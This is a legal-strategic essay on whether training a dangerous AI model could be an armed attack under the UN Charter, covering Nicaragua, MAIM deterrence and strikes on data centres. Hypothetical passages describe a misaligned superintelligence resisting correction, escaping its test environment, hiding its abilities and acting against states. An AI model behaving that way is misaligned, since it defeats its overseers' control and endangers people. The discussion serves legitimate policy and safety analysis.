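# Whether training a dangerous AI model could be an armed attack or the imminent threat of one

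## What do the rules on force say, and what is a training run?

The law on when one state may use force against another rests on the 1945 Charter of the United Nations. Member states give up armed force as a tool of policy but keep a right to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. They also give the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, the power to impose sanctions or authorise force on behalf of all. The Charter does not define an armed attack. The committee that drafted the self-defence clause did not debate a definition, and Martynova (2025), in *Article 51 and cyberspace*, infers that the meaning was uncontroversial in the final stages of the Second World War.

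The meaning of "armed attack" is much less clear with artificial intelligence. A company or government that trains a very capable AI model does not fire a weapon or cross a border. Computers in a data centre run calculations for weeks or months and produce a file. Other states may still fear that the model's owner means to use it against them, or that nobody will be able to control it, and they may not want to wait to find out. If the training were an armed attack, or (on many readings) the imminent threat of one, they could claim a right to destroy the data centre in self-defence. Otherwise, the strike would itself be an unlawful use of force unless the Security Council had authorised it.

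### Three thresholds in the Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires every member to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of another state. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that the same prohibition exists in customary law, which binds states independently of any treaty. "Force" here means armed force, a reading that Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, bases on other provisions of the Charter and its drafting history. On Buchan's account, the use of any weapon, whether a missile or software, counts as force if it has the right kind of effects. Physical harm to people or property clearly qualifies. A growing number of states would also include harm to computer systems and data if it is comparable to the harm a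 conventional attack causes. Martynova reports that France and the United Kingdom would also include severe economic harm from a cyber operation.

Ordinary economic pressure does not count as force. Nicaragua complained that the United States had cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and later embargoed its trade. The Court found that these measures did not breach even the rule against coercive intervention, which covers conduct well short of force.

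Article 39 empowers the Security Council to determine that a threat to the peace exists. Once it has done so, the Council can order sanctions under Article 41, including a complete break in trade and communications. Under Article 42 it can authorise military action if it considers that sanctions would not be enough, and it need not try them first. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace either, and Article 39 does not require a breach of Article 2(4), so the Council can act before any state has done anything unlawful. To do so, it needs nine votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members.

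Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member. Under this article, a state may use force on its own judgment, without asking the Council first. It must report its measures to the Council immediately, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. The right lasts only until the Council has taken the steps needed to restore peace. The Court held in *Nicaragua* that other states may help only after the victim has declared itself attacked and requested their help.

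A training run could therefore be a threat to the peace without being force or an armed attack. States that feared it would then have to win a vote in the Council, whose permanent members include the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers.

### The gap between force and armed attack

The *Nicaragua* case arose from a campaign by the United States against Nicaragua's government in the early 1980s. The United States backed the contras, a rebel army. It also mined Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base. It argued that it was acting in collective self-defence because Nicaragua had attacked El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, so the Court had to decide what an armed attack is.

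The Court distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms, which are unlawful but are not armed attacks. Troops crossing a border are the standard example of an armed attack. A state can also commit one by sending irregular fighters, if the "scale and effects" of their operation would have made it an armed attack rather than "a mere frontier incident" had regular soldiers carried it out. The Court added that supplying weapons to rebels is not enough. It gave no figures, but scale presumably covers the size of the operation, and effects the deaths, destruction or loss of territory that follow. Lawyers now use "scale and effects" as a general test for whether an operation is an armed attack, including for cyber operations.

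The war between Eritrea and Ethiopia gives one example of fighting that was not an armed attack and one that probably was. On 6 and 7 May 1998, small patrols clashed on an unmarked stretch of the border near the town of Badme, and by Eritrea's account eight of its soldiers died. On 12 May, at least two Eritrean brigades with tanks and artillery attacked Badme and several other places, driving back the militia and police who held them. Eritrea later argued that it had acted in self-defence against the earlier shooting. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2005) rejected this argument because encounters between small infantry units, even deadly ones, are not an armed attack. It found that the 12 May invasion breached Article 2(4). The Commission did not need to classify the invasion under Article 51 to find Eritrea liable, but an advance by regular brigades closely fits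 the Court's standard example of an armed attack. The Commission did not explain how serious fighting must be, between these two cases, to count as an armed attack.

*Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission Finds Eritrean Liability for Start of Conflict* (Opinio Juris, 2005) suggested that the threshold for an armed attack may extend the idea of proportionality, since some skirmishes pose so little danger that they call for no response beyond the skirmish itself. The threshold disadvantages a state that suffers lesser force because, according to the Court, other states may not use arms to help it. The victim may take proportionate countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts intended to make the wrongdoer stop. The Court declined to decide whether the victim could ever use force in response.

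The United States has never accepted the gap between a use of force and an armed attack. It regards every unlawful use of force as an armed attack, as Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Terminological Precision and International Cyber Law* (2021). Most states follow the Court. The American position would make it easier to justify striking a data centre, but the attacking state would still have to show that the training was an unlawful use of force. The history of cyber operations suggests how high the majority's threshold is. Some have done serious damage, but Martynova finds that none has so far qualified as an armed attack, because their intensity was too low.

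Politicians and journalists tend to ask instead whether something is an "act of war", but the Charter has no such category. The word "war" occurs in its preamble and in passages about the Second World War, but neither the right of self-defence nor the Council's power to act against threats to the peace depends on it. War used to be a formal legal condition. According to a paper in the National Academies' *Proceedings of a Workshop on Deterring Cyberattacks*, a state usually created that condition by declaring war, and fighting alone was not enough. Since 1949 lawyers have used the term "armed conflict". Whether an armed conflict exists determines which rules govern the fighting, but not whether anyone was entitled to start it.

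American officials still use the older phrase "act of war." The Pentagon told a Senate committee that the President would decide case by case what counts as one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What constitutes an act of war in the cyber domain?* But the text of the Pentagon's legal manual avoids the phrase, according to Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual*. A president who called a foreign training run an act of war would be making a political judgment, and would still need a legal basis in the UN Charter for bombing it.

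### Force before the attack begins

States and scholars disagree on whether a state may use force before an attack has started. Article 51 applies if an attack "occurs", which on a strict reading excludes anything earlier, but supporters of anticipatory self-defence reply that customary law also covers an imminent attack. The Court expressed no view in *Nicaragua* because neither party had raised the point. The United States claims a right of self-defence against an armed attack "or imminent threat thereof" (Congressional Research Service, *Use of Force in Cyberspace*). Martynova reports that Germany rules out strikes on a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack, and Brazil finds no basis for "preventive" self-defence in the Charter or in custom. Both states were discussing cyber operations. Even those who accept anticipatory self-defence require the attack to be imminent.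 Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, interprets "imminent" strictly, to mean that the attack is unavoidable and so close that no time remains to try anything else. In Roscini's view, neither the text of Article 51 nor the general practice of states supports using force against an attack that is merely possible.

### What happens in a training run

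Most of today's advanced AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output, such as an answer. Developers usually start with random weights and feed the network an enormous quantity of text and other data. The network predicts how the text continues, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can produce fluent text and working computer code. Developers later set it tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They also use a lot of electricity, which is one reason a foreign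 government might hope to detect them.

Developers test the model during and after training to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Some tests are lists of questions. In others, the model works as an agent, meaning it receives a goal, a computer and software tools, and takes many steps on its own. If those tools reach an outside network, the model can affect the world before the developer releases it. The developer releases the model by offering it to users through an online service or by publishing the weights so that anyone can run a copy.

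Developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it, so nobody can be sure at the start of a training run how dangerous the model will be. Models are also general-purpose, so one that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who wants to repair them and the attacker who wants to exploit them. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) concludes that the amount of computation used in training does not make a model a weapon, but that a model can become one if people intentionally develop, modify or deploy it to produce military effects. That test comes from the law on weapons and the conduct of war, and a weapon is not in itself an attack. Still, the test suggests that the developer's purpose may matter more than the size of the run.

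Two dangers raise the legal question. The first is that a state might deliberately use AI to dominate others. If its model far surpassed those of its rivals at breaking into networks, designing weapons or planning campaigns, it might be able to disable their defences before they could respond. This fear is greatest with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

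The other danger is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Training rewards what a system does, and a system can earn the reward for reasons its developers never had in mind. Buchan lists more ordinary sources of unintended behaviour: flawed training data, surroundings unlike those in training, abilities that emerge as the system keeps learning, and internal workings its developers cannot explain. Buchan's examples are systems already deployed, such as a drone whose faulty face recognition leads it to kill the wrong person. A misaligned superintelligence would be a worse problem, because it could pursue the wrong aim competently and resist correction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats that prospect as serious enough to justify narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort.

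### Three cases

Three imagined cases keep the legal difficulties apart.

In the dominance case, a state trains a model and says it will use the model to overpower its rivals. The state itself is acting, and its purpose is openly hostile. But it has not yet used the model, which may turn out weaker than the state's leaders hope.

In the accident case, a company trains a model for profit, with no wish to harm any country. The model may still escape the company's control and harm every country, including the company's own. The possible damage is greater than in most wars, but the case lacks nearly everything lawyers look for in an attack: a state behind it, a hostile purpose and a chosen victim.

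In the spill-over case, a model still in training or testing causes damage abroad that no one ordered, so this is the only one of the three cases that already has effects to measure. For example, the model might escape its test environment and enter foreign computer networks. If it only slowed a retailer's website for an afternoon, the harm would be less than that of the patrol clashes at Badme. But it might also disable air traffic control and cause airliners to crash, killing people on another state's territory. Buchan cites this kind of crash as a clear use of force when a state causes it by a cyber attack.

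## Who argues that building such a system is itself an attack?

The best-known version of this claim comes from writers on strategy. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They forecast that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting superiority. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other with nuclear weapons even after being hit first. Six months later Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, used language closer to law. They wrote that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of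 war" and that a rival that threatens to sabotage the project is defending itself.

### The argument for sabotage

The argument begins with the claim that a state that alone had superintelligence could put superhuman AI scientists and engineers to work on missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the speed at which this state could invent and field new weapons would matter more than any single weapon. The state might even find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear arsenals. Most military advantages harm rivals but are bearable, whereas this one would probably let the state dominate them completely.

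The state might promise to use its model only for peaceful purposes, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would not be reassured by American promises. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers one remedy, in which the United States writes into its model's rules that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard. Delaney suspects that Washington would be reluctant to accept such strict limits.

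If sole possession of superintelligence brings overwhelming power and no assurance can be trusted, powerful states will see a rival's sole access to it as an imminent threat to their existence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger to become acute with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. This could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and because humans would supervise so little of it, the developer might also lose control of the result. Even the developer's allies would then have reason to worry. The argument therefore covers the accident case as well as the dominance case.

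Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage is feasible. The data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a state cannot easily put them underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Delaney ranks the possible measures from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs, covert damage to cables and power connections, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear detonations. Supporters of MAIM want states to escalate slowly through steps like these and to signal in advance what would provoke them. They hope the threat of sabotage will push rivals into accepting inspections and a negotiated slowdown.

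Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja explain that under MAIM, states disrupt a project when they perceive an imminent threat, "not in response to an attack". By their description, training is not yet an attack, so their case for self-defence has to rest on imminence.

Critics object that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which leaves rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. That reply makes imminence harder to show, because on Roscini's strict reading an attack is "imminent" only if no time remains to try anything other than force. A state with months left would have to explain why it could not negotiate or go to the Security Council.

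A government would also find it hard to claim self-defence for an operation it denies. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage can deter even if nobody learns who carried it out, but a state that claims self-defence must report its actions to the Security Council. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice counted the lack of a report against the American plea of self-defence.

### Self-defence or coercion?

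Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* for RAND, an American research organisation. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The RAND researchers also warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. They doubt that the threat would deter a determined rival, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged.

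Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that a rival threatening sabotage is trying to preserve some balance of power. This reply is persuasive only if the developer is bidding for dominance. A company that trains a model for profit is not coercing anyone, however dangerous the model may be. Even against an openly hostile state, the reply does not establish a right to use force. The Charter does not allow states to fight to preserve a balance of power, and a coercive policy is not necessarily an armed attack. The threat of sabotage also needs its own legal basis, because Article 2(4) forbids a state from threatening to bomb a data centre if the bombing would be unlawful.

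Mueller has since helped to develop an alternative. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. Self-defence is lawful only if it is necessary, so the better a state can protect itself by such means, the weaker its legal case for destroying a foreign data centre.

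Other critics doubt that one state would gain overwhelming power. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that abilities may improve gradually, so that no country gets far ahead, and that a rival may be able to steal the leader's model. States could also harden their nuclear forces against AI-enabled attacks. Lawfare contributors are also unsure that advanced AI would cancel nuclear deterrence, partly because nuclear weapons and their delivery systems are relatively unsophisticated and may be hard to interfere with.

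Wildeford and Delaney's other main objection is that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A developer can make each training run slightly more ambitious than the last without ever taking a step that clearly calls for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a recognisable line, and that vague lines can deter too. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. Vagueness may help a state frighten its rivals, but it doesn't help the state justify a strike afterwards, because it must then identify the attack it was answering.

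Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently regard training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale". They think MAIM can work only if governments start to see advanced training runs or large data centres as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet view building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they expect norms to adapt. That concession weakens any claim that building such a system is already an attack under existing law, because customary law depends on what states do and accept as law.

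Delaney later estimated how likely the MAIM dynamic is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose its government or its place as a great power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The combined probability is about 25 per cent. These figures are one researcher's judgments about what governments would do, and a government may well act without a legal right. Delaney adds that a United States able to overpower China might still decide that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. China's fear could be reasonable even if no American leader had decided to attack.

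### Jacob Stokes on Chinese data centres

The idea of striking data centres reached a wider audience in September 2026 through Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes now helps lead Indo-Pacific security research at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 (2026) reported that, at an online event on 3 September, Stokes called on the United States to start preparing for extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. The aim would be to stop China from being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes also urged American agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify these measures.

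Some accounts turned this into a proposal to attack. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. Stokes's written recommendations, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), are milder. The executive summary does not mention strikes. It advises the US government to hold a scenario exercise on "when and how" the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China.

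Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that conventional munitions could destroy data centres. In these passages, Stokes assesses what a government could do and what might follow, but does not claim that Chinese training would be an attack on the United States.

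The summary even counts against that claim. CNAS says that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to apply the technology to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If Stokes is right, the danger to other states depends heavily on decisions made after training. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected to strikes on similar grounds, calling it reckless to bomb data centres over uses that might never happen.

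### Five legal claims

Unlike strategists, lawyers cannot treat "act of war", "imminent threat" and "self-defence" as almost interchangeable, because a state that objects to a rival's training run could be making any of five claims. Each has its own conditions, and only some could justify force.

| Legal claim | What has to be true | What the objecting state may do |
|---|---|---|
| The training is an armed attack | The training is itself a use of force, with grave enough scale and effects | Use necessary and proportionate force at once, and ask allies to help |
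| The training is the imminent threat of an armed attack | A later operation would be an armed attack, and it is imminent; some states reject this ground altogether | Use force early, but only as much as it takes to prevent that attack |
| The training is an unlawful threat of force | A state signals that it is ready to use unlawful force against another | Protest, bring a legal claim where a court has jurisdiction, or take countermeasures short of force |
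| The training is a threat to the peace | The Security Council determines that it is; no state need have broken the law | Ask the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force |
| The training breaches a duty of care (due diligence) | A state has not taken reasonable steps to stop an activity under its control from harming other states | Demand that the state meet its duty and repair any damage, or take countermeasures short of force |

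The MAIM argument could support several of these claims. A declared bid for dominance might be a threat of force, and might help to show that an attack is imminent. The risk of losing control fits a due diligence claim better, because a government can breach that duty through carelessness, without intending harm. If the race raises the danger of war, the Security Council could treat it as a threat to the peace. The argument offers much less support for the claim that training is already an armed attack, since nearly all the harm it describes would come later.

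Evidence that proves one legal claim may not help prove another. If a president announces that a new model will force neighbouring states to surrender, the speech could be an unlawful threat even if the model turns out to be useless. If engineers warn their government that a company's model keeps escaping its test environment, and the government does nothing, their warning would be good evidence of a failure of due diligence but would not show that anyone planned an attack.

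The legal claim a government makes also determines how quickly it may act and whether it may act alone. It may bomb the data centre immediately if the training is an armed attack, but it needs the Security Council's authorisation if the training is only a threat to the peace. The United States and China could each veto action against their own developers. A government that bombs the data centre when its claim permits only protest or countermeasures has used force unlawfully. If the strike is grave enough, it is itself an armed attack, and the state that hosted the training run may defend itself with force and call on its allies for help.

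A state might not need to claim self-defence to justify milder sabotage. A cyber operation that interrupts a training run for a few days, with no physical damage, might fall below the threshold of force. It would probably still be unlawful if it were unprovoked. But if the host state had breached its duty of due diligence, the operation, unlike a missile strike, might be defensible as a countermeasure, so long as it was proportionate and aimed at making the host state comply.

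## Can building something be an armed attack before it is used?

A government that wanted to bomb a foreign data centre would have its strongest legal case if the training run itself counted as an armed attack, because it would not need to prove that a later attack was coming.

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen concluded in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024) that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, so the United States could not respond to it in self-defence. They were writing about a race for economic and military advantage. A model built to overpower every rival, or one that might escape its developer, is more frightening, so building one should be checked against each thing an armed attack requires: an act of force, a weapon or something equivalent, and effects on another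 state.

### Act, means and effects

The nearest thing to an official list of forcible acts is the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974). The Assembly wrote it to guide the Security Council, and "aggression" is not quite the same term as "armed attack". The two are close, though. The French text of Article 51, which is as authoritative as the English, has "agression armée", as Green (2015), in *The Ratione Temporis Elements of Self-Defence*, points out, and the International Court borrowed part of the list in *Nicaragua* to explain what an armed attack is. Article 1 defines aggression as the use of armed force by one state against another, and Article 3 gives seven examples:

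- invading, attacking, occupying or forcibly annexing another state's territory
- bombarding that territory, or using any weapons against it
- blockading another state's ports or coasts
- attacking its armed forces or its sea and air fleets
- misusing troops that another state has agreed to host, or keeping them there after the agreement ends
- letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third
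- sending armed bands or mercenaries whose attacks are as grave as the other acts, or being substantially involved in such attacks

None of these covers making, buying, testing or stockpiling a weapon. The omission was almost certainly deliberate, since the preamble refers to weapons of mass destruction and the danger of a world conflict, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them. A state can commit the last two acts on the list without using force itself, but only if someone else attacks.

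Under Article 4, the list is not exhaustive, and the Security Council may determine that other acts are aggression. A government could therefore ask the Council to condemn a training run as aggression. The article does not give a state acting alone the same power.

The need for a weapon is less of an obstacle, since using software can be force if it has the right kind of effects. Dinstein notes in *Computer Network Attacks and Self-Defense* that even a means as crude as poisoning desert wells could have extremely grave results. Australia, Estonia, France and the United States also judge cyber force mainly by its consequences, according to International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026). An AI model could therefore be the means of an armed attack. But if consequences decide the matter, a model that could shut down a power grid is not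 an attack before it is used, just as a howitzer in storage is not.

Effects are the hardest element of an armed attack to find in a training run. Dinstein classifies government break-ins to foreign computers by what they cause. Espionage is not an armed attack, and neither is disruption that kills nobody and destroys nothing significant. A break-in is an armed attack if it kills patients by cutting off life support, floods inhabited land by shutting down a dam's control computers, or melts the core of a nuclear reactor. An ordinary training run does not involve a break-in. It may alarm foreign governments and shift the balance of power, but it does no violence to anyone.

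The spill-over case does have effects, which may be as grave as crashed airliners, but the possible armed attack is the intrusion that causes the crashes, not the months of training before it. This affects what the victim may bomb. It could argue that it had to destroy the data centre to stop the intrusion, but not if the model has copied itself and now runs somewhere else.

In an article for International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), Katie Johnston finds that AI does not change the threshold for an armed attack. The article is about AI that decides on the use of force or helps humans decide, not about the training of models. The law on resorting to force applies regardless of how or why anyone made the decision, so an attack ordered by a machine must meet the same test as one ordered by a general. Using AI also does not make a given use of force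 graver. If that is right, a state that objects to a training run must still identify a use of force and show that it is grave enough, even though the technology is new. Johnston also holds that an armed attack does not require fault or intention, so a lack of hostile intent would not by itself settle whether an accident could qualify.

### Arms for rebels

The *Nicaragua* ruling on arming rebels is the closest judicial guide to whether building a model could be an armed attack, because a state that arms rebels equips others for violence without committing it. The International Court of Justice accepted that weapons had passed through Nicaragua to El Salvador's rebels intermittently between July 1979 and early 1981. The court was not satisfied that Nicaragua's government was responsible, but it held that even if the government had been, the flow of arms at its peak would not have been an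 armed attack. Dinstein notes that Judges Schwebel and Jennings sharply dissented on whether such support could ever count as one.

The Court also found that arming the contras and giving them military training involved a threat or use of force by the United States. Merely funding them did not, although it was still an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs.

El Salvador's rebels were receiving working weapons while they fought their government. If supplying those weapons was not an armed attack, it is hard to see how producing a model that nobody has yet used against anyone could be one. The cases do differ, because the rebels made their own decision to fight, whereas a state that trains a model for its own use needs no one else's decision. That difference would make the state fully responsible for an attack once it came, but it would not mean that the attack began any earlier. American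 weapons and training for the contras counted as force because the contras were fighting. The Court relied on a General Assembly declaration under which helping rebels breaches the ban on force only when the rebels' own acts involve a threat or use of force.

### When an attack begins

An armed attack can begin before anyone fires. Dinstein imagines troops who cross a border into a remote area and take up positions unnoticed. Even if the defenders fire first when they discover the troops, the invader has already attacked. Dinstein extends this reasoning to the Japanese aircraft that flew towards Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. He argues that Japan would still have been the attacker if American planes had shot the aircraft down over the open sea.

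Dinstein calls this "interceptive" rather than anticipatory self-defence, and places it within Article 51 because the attack is already in motion. In his view, a threat alone is not enough, and it must be plain to any unbiased observer that "the die has been cast".

The aircraft that attacked Pearl Harbor came from carriers that had left Japan on 26 November 1941, with orders to turn back if talks in Washington succeeded. Because of those orders, it is less clear that the attack had begun when the fleet sailed than that it had begun when the planes took off. Nobody would say it began years earlier, when Japanese shipyards were building the carriers.

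Training a model is more like building the ships. When a run starts, the developer does not know what the model will be able to do, the model has no target, and the operators can stop the computers at any time. Connecting a finished model to the networks through which it will attack, with a chosen target and a plan, would be the equivalent of sailing, and instructing it to begin would be the equivalent of take-off. In the dominance case, a leader's speech about overpowering rivals may reveal what the model is for, but it does not start an attack, because the model does not yet exist.

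Dinstein applies the same reasoning to computer networks. An intrusion that has not yet caused harm may still be the first step of an inevitable armed attack, and the victim may then respond if it reasonably interprets the information it has that way. Implants that a state places in foreign systems for possible later use are harder to classify. In both cases, however, the intruder is already inside the victim's network, while a model in training normally is not.

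### What the law says about preparation

UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), affirms that international law applies to "matters governed by it" that occur "throughout all stages of the ..." of military AI, from pre-design to decommissioning. A state that had bombed a data centre might cite the resolution in its defence, but if no existing rule treats designing a model as force, the resolution does not create one. It also expressly excludes civilian AI, which includes a company's commercial training run.

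The United States co-sponsored the UN General Assembly resolution, which passed by 159 votes to 2. The following year the Assembly adopted a successor by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, but the United States opposed it and promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". A new customary rule on AI development would be difficult to establish if a leading developer objected.

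In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) finds that the law only weakly regulates peacetime preparation for war, such as developing and stockpiling arms, positioning forces, gathering intelligence and training soldiers. Some preparations, such as moving ammunition to a border, may amount to a threat of force, but Lubin considers the doctrine on such threats too undeveloped to control preparation effectively. The International Criminal Court can try individuals for planning or preparing aggression, but the threshold is very high, and the court's definition of the crime requires that the act of aggression took place.

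The legal duty that comes closest to covering a training run is in Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. A state that develops a new weapon must check whether international law would forbid its use. Lubin points out that the United States, India, Iran and Israel have not joined the treaty, and that only a handful of its 174 parties publicly acknowledge carrying out such reviews. The duty is also based on the assumption that states will keep developing weapons. A party that skips the review violates the treaty, but that violation is not an armed attack.

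Lubin wants the law to apply from the design stage. In one thought experiment, engineers train a drone fleet on data from battles in open countryside, and an army then sends it into a crowded city. The drones flag people repairing rooftop antennas as suspicious, and overloaded commanders approve too many strikes. Lubin asks when the law should treat the development and the inevitable deployment as one continuous violation. The question applies well to AI models, since much of their later behaviour depends on their training. But Lubin is arguing for a change in the law, and even a continuous violation would need the deployment to complete it. The theory would therefore help to assign blame after an attack more than it would justify bombing the engineers beforehand.

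### From buying chips to using the model

Suppose a defence ministry sets out to train a model that can break into foreign military networks. When it buys the chips, it uses no force, has no weapon and causes no effects abroad, however hostile its reasons. If it sent troops to seize a foreign chip factory, the invasion would be an armed attack regardless of the AI project.

During training, the model may acquire abilities that could do serious harm, so by the end of the run it may be usable as a means of attack. But training involves no act against another state and has no effect on one, unless the model practises with tools that reach outside networks.

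All three elements could plausibly first occur together during testing. The ministry attacks nobody by trying the model on a replica of a foreign power grid in its own laboratory. But if it tries the model on the real grid and hospital patients die, it has used force and probably committed an armed attack, even if it calls the operation a test. The same would be true if it fired an experimental missile into a neighbour's town. If the model escaped from the laboratory and caused the same deaths without an order, the victim would also have to show that the ministry was responsible.

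Releasing the model to the ministry's own forces is still preparation, like delivering a new aircraft to a squadron. If the ministry gives the model to foreign rebels who use it to blow up power stations, *Nicaragua* applies fairly directly. On the Court's view, the gift may be a threat or use of force, but it is not an armed attack. Publishing the weights for anyone to download is even further from an armed attack, because the ministry is then not backing any particular fighters.

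The clearest case of an armed attack is using the model. When the ministry instructs it to crash a rival's military aircraft, the ministry uses force with a weapon and sets grave effects in motion. On Dinstein's account, the rival may respond once that operation is irrevocably under way, even before any aircraft has crashed.

### A model that launches itself

These stages assume that somebody decides to use the model after building it. A government has to launch a missile, but a model that can act on its own may not need an order. A misaligned superintelligence might become able to break out of the data centre halfway through training, hide that ability, and start acting against other countries before its developers had finished or tested it. The last human decision would then have been to start the training run or to let it continue. On this argument, starting the run already begins the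 attack, like setting the timer on a bomb, because nobody has to do anything more.

The argument is right that an attack does not need a second human decision. A state that plants a time bomb in a foreign airport has begun an attack even if its agents then go home. In a variant of the dominance case, a state could similarly design a training run so that the computers automatically sent the model to destroy a rival's military systems as soon as it reached a certain test score. Completing the run would then launch the attack, and a rival that struck in the run's last hours would have a good claim to have intercepted an attack.

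A bomb-maker expects the bomb to explode, but a developer who starts an ordinary training run does not know whether the model will be able to escape, whether it will try, or what it will do if it succeeds. Dinstein's test requires an attack that is obviously inevitable, and a risk of catastrophe can be far too high to accept without meeting that test. The operators also have weeks or months in which to halt the run. That is not decisive by itself, since Japan might have radioed its pilots to turn back on their way to Pearl Harbor. But those pilots had orders to bomb a particular target, and in the accident case nobody has given the model any such order.

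Even when a training run ends in an automatic launch, the attack begins around the end of training, not on the first day. Until the model approaches the required score, nobody can say whether it will reach it, and the state is still trying to build its weapon.

A self-launching model does deprive the defender of warning, because there is never a period when the weapon is finished but unused. *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity* (Grimal and Pollard, 2022) addresses a related problem with AI in physical machines, and proposes recalibrating the requirement of necessity so that a state could lawfully act earlier. That proposal concerns how soon a state may respond to a danger, and the argument from self-launching models also fits better under that question. Losing the time to react is a reason to act early, but it does not make the training itself an act of force.

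## What did the International Court say about possessing nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that frightens other states before anyone uses it. In the proceedings for *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), some governments argued before the International Court of Justice that merely possessing such weapons is an unlawful threat of force. The Court neither accepted nor flatly rejected the argument. Its reasoning suggests what a government would have to prove to make the same claim about an AI model.

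### The question before the Court

In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. An advisory opinion does not bind states, but it is an authoritative statement of the law. Since 1961, the Assembly had declared that any use of nuclear weapons would violate the Charter. Most of the nuclear powers rejected those declarations, which would have been much harder to dismiss with the Court's support. The Assembly also cited concern about slow progress on disarmament in its request. Twenty-eight states filed written statements.

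The question put to the Court covered only the threat and use of nuclear weapons, although the preamble to the request described their "continuing existence and development" as a serious risk to humanity. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (Weeramantry, 1996) therefore did not consider whether states may possess, assemble or test the weapons. Possession mattered to the Court's answer only because some states said that it amounted to a threat.

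### From possession to threat

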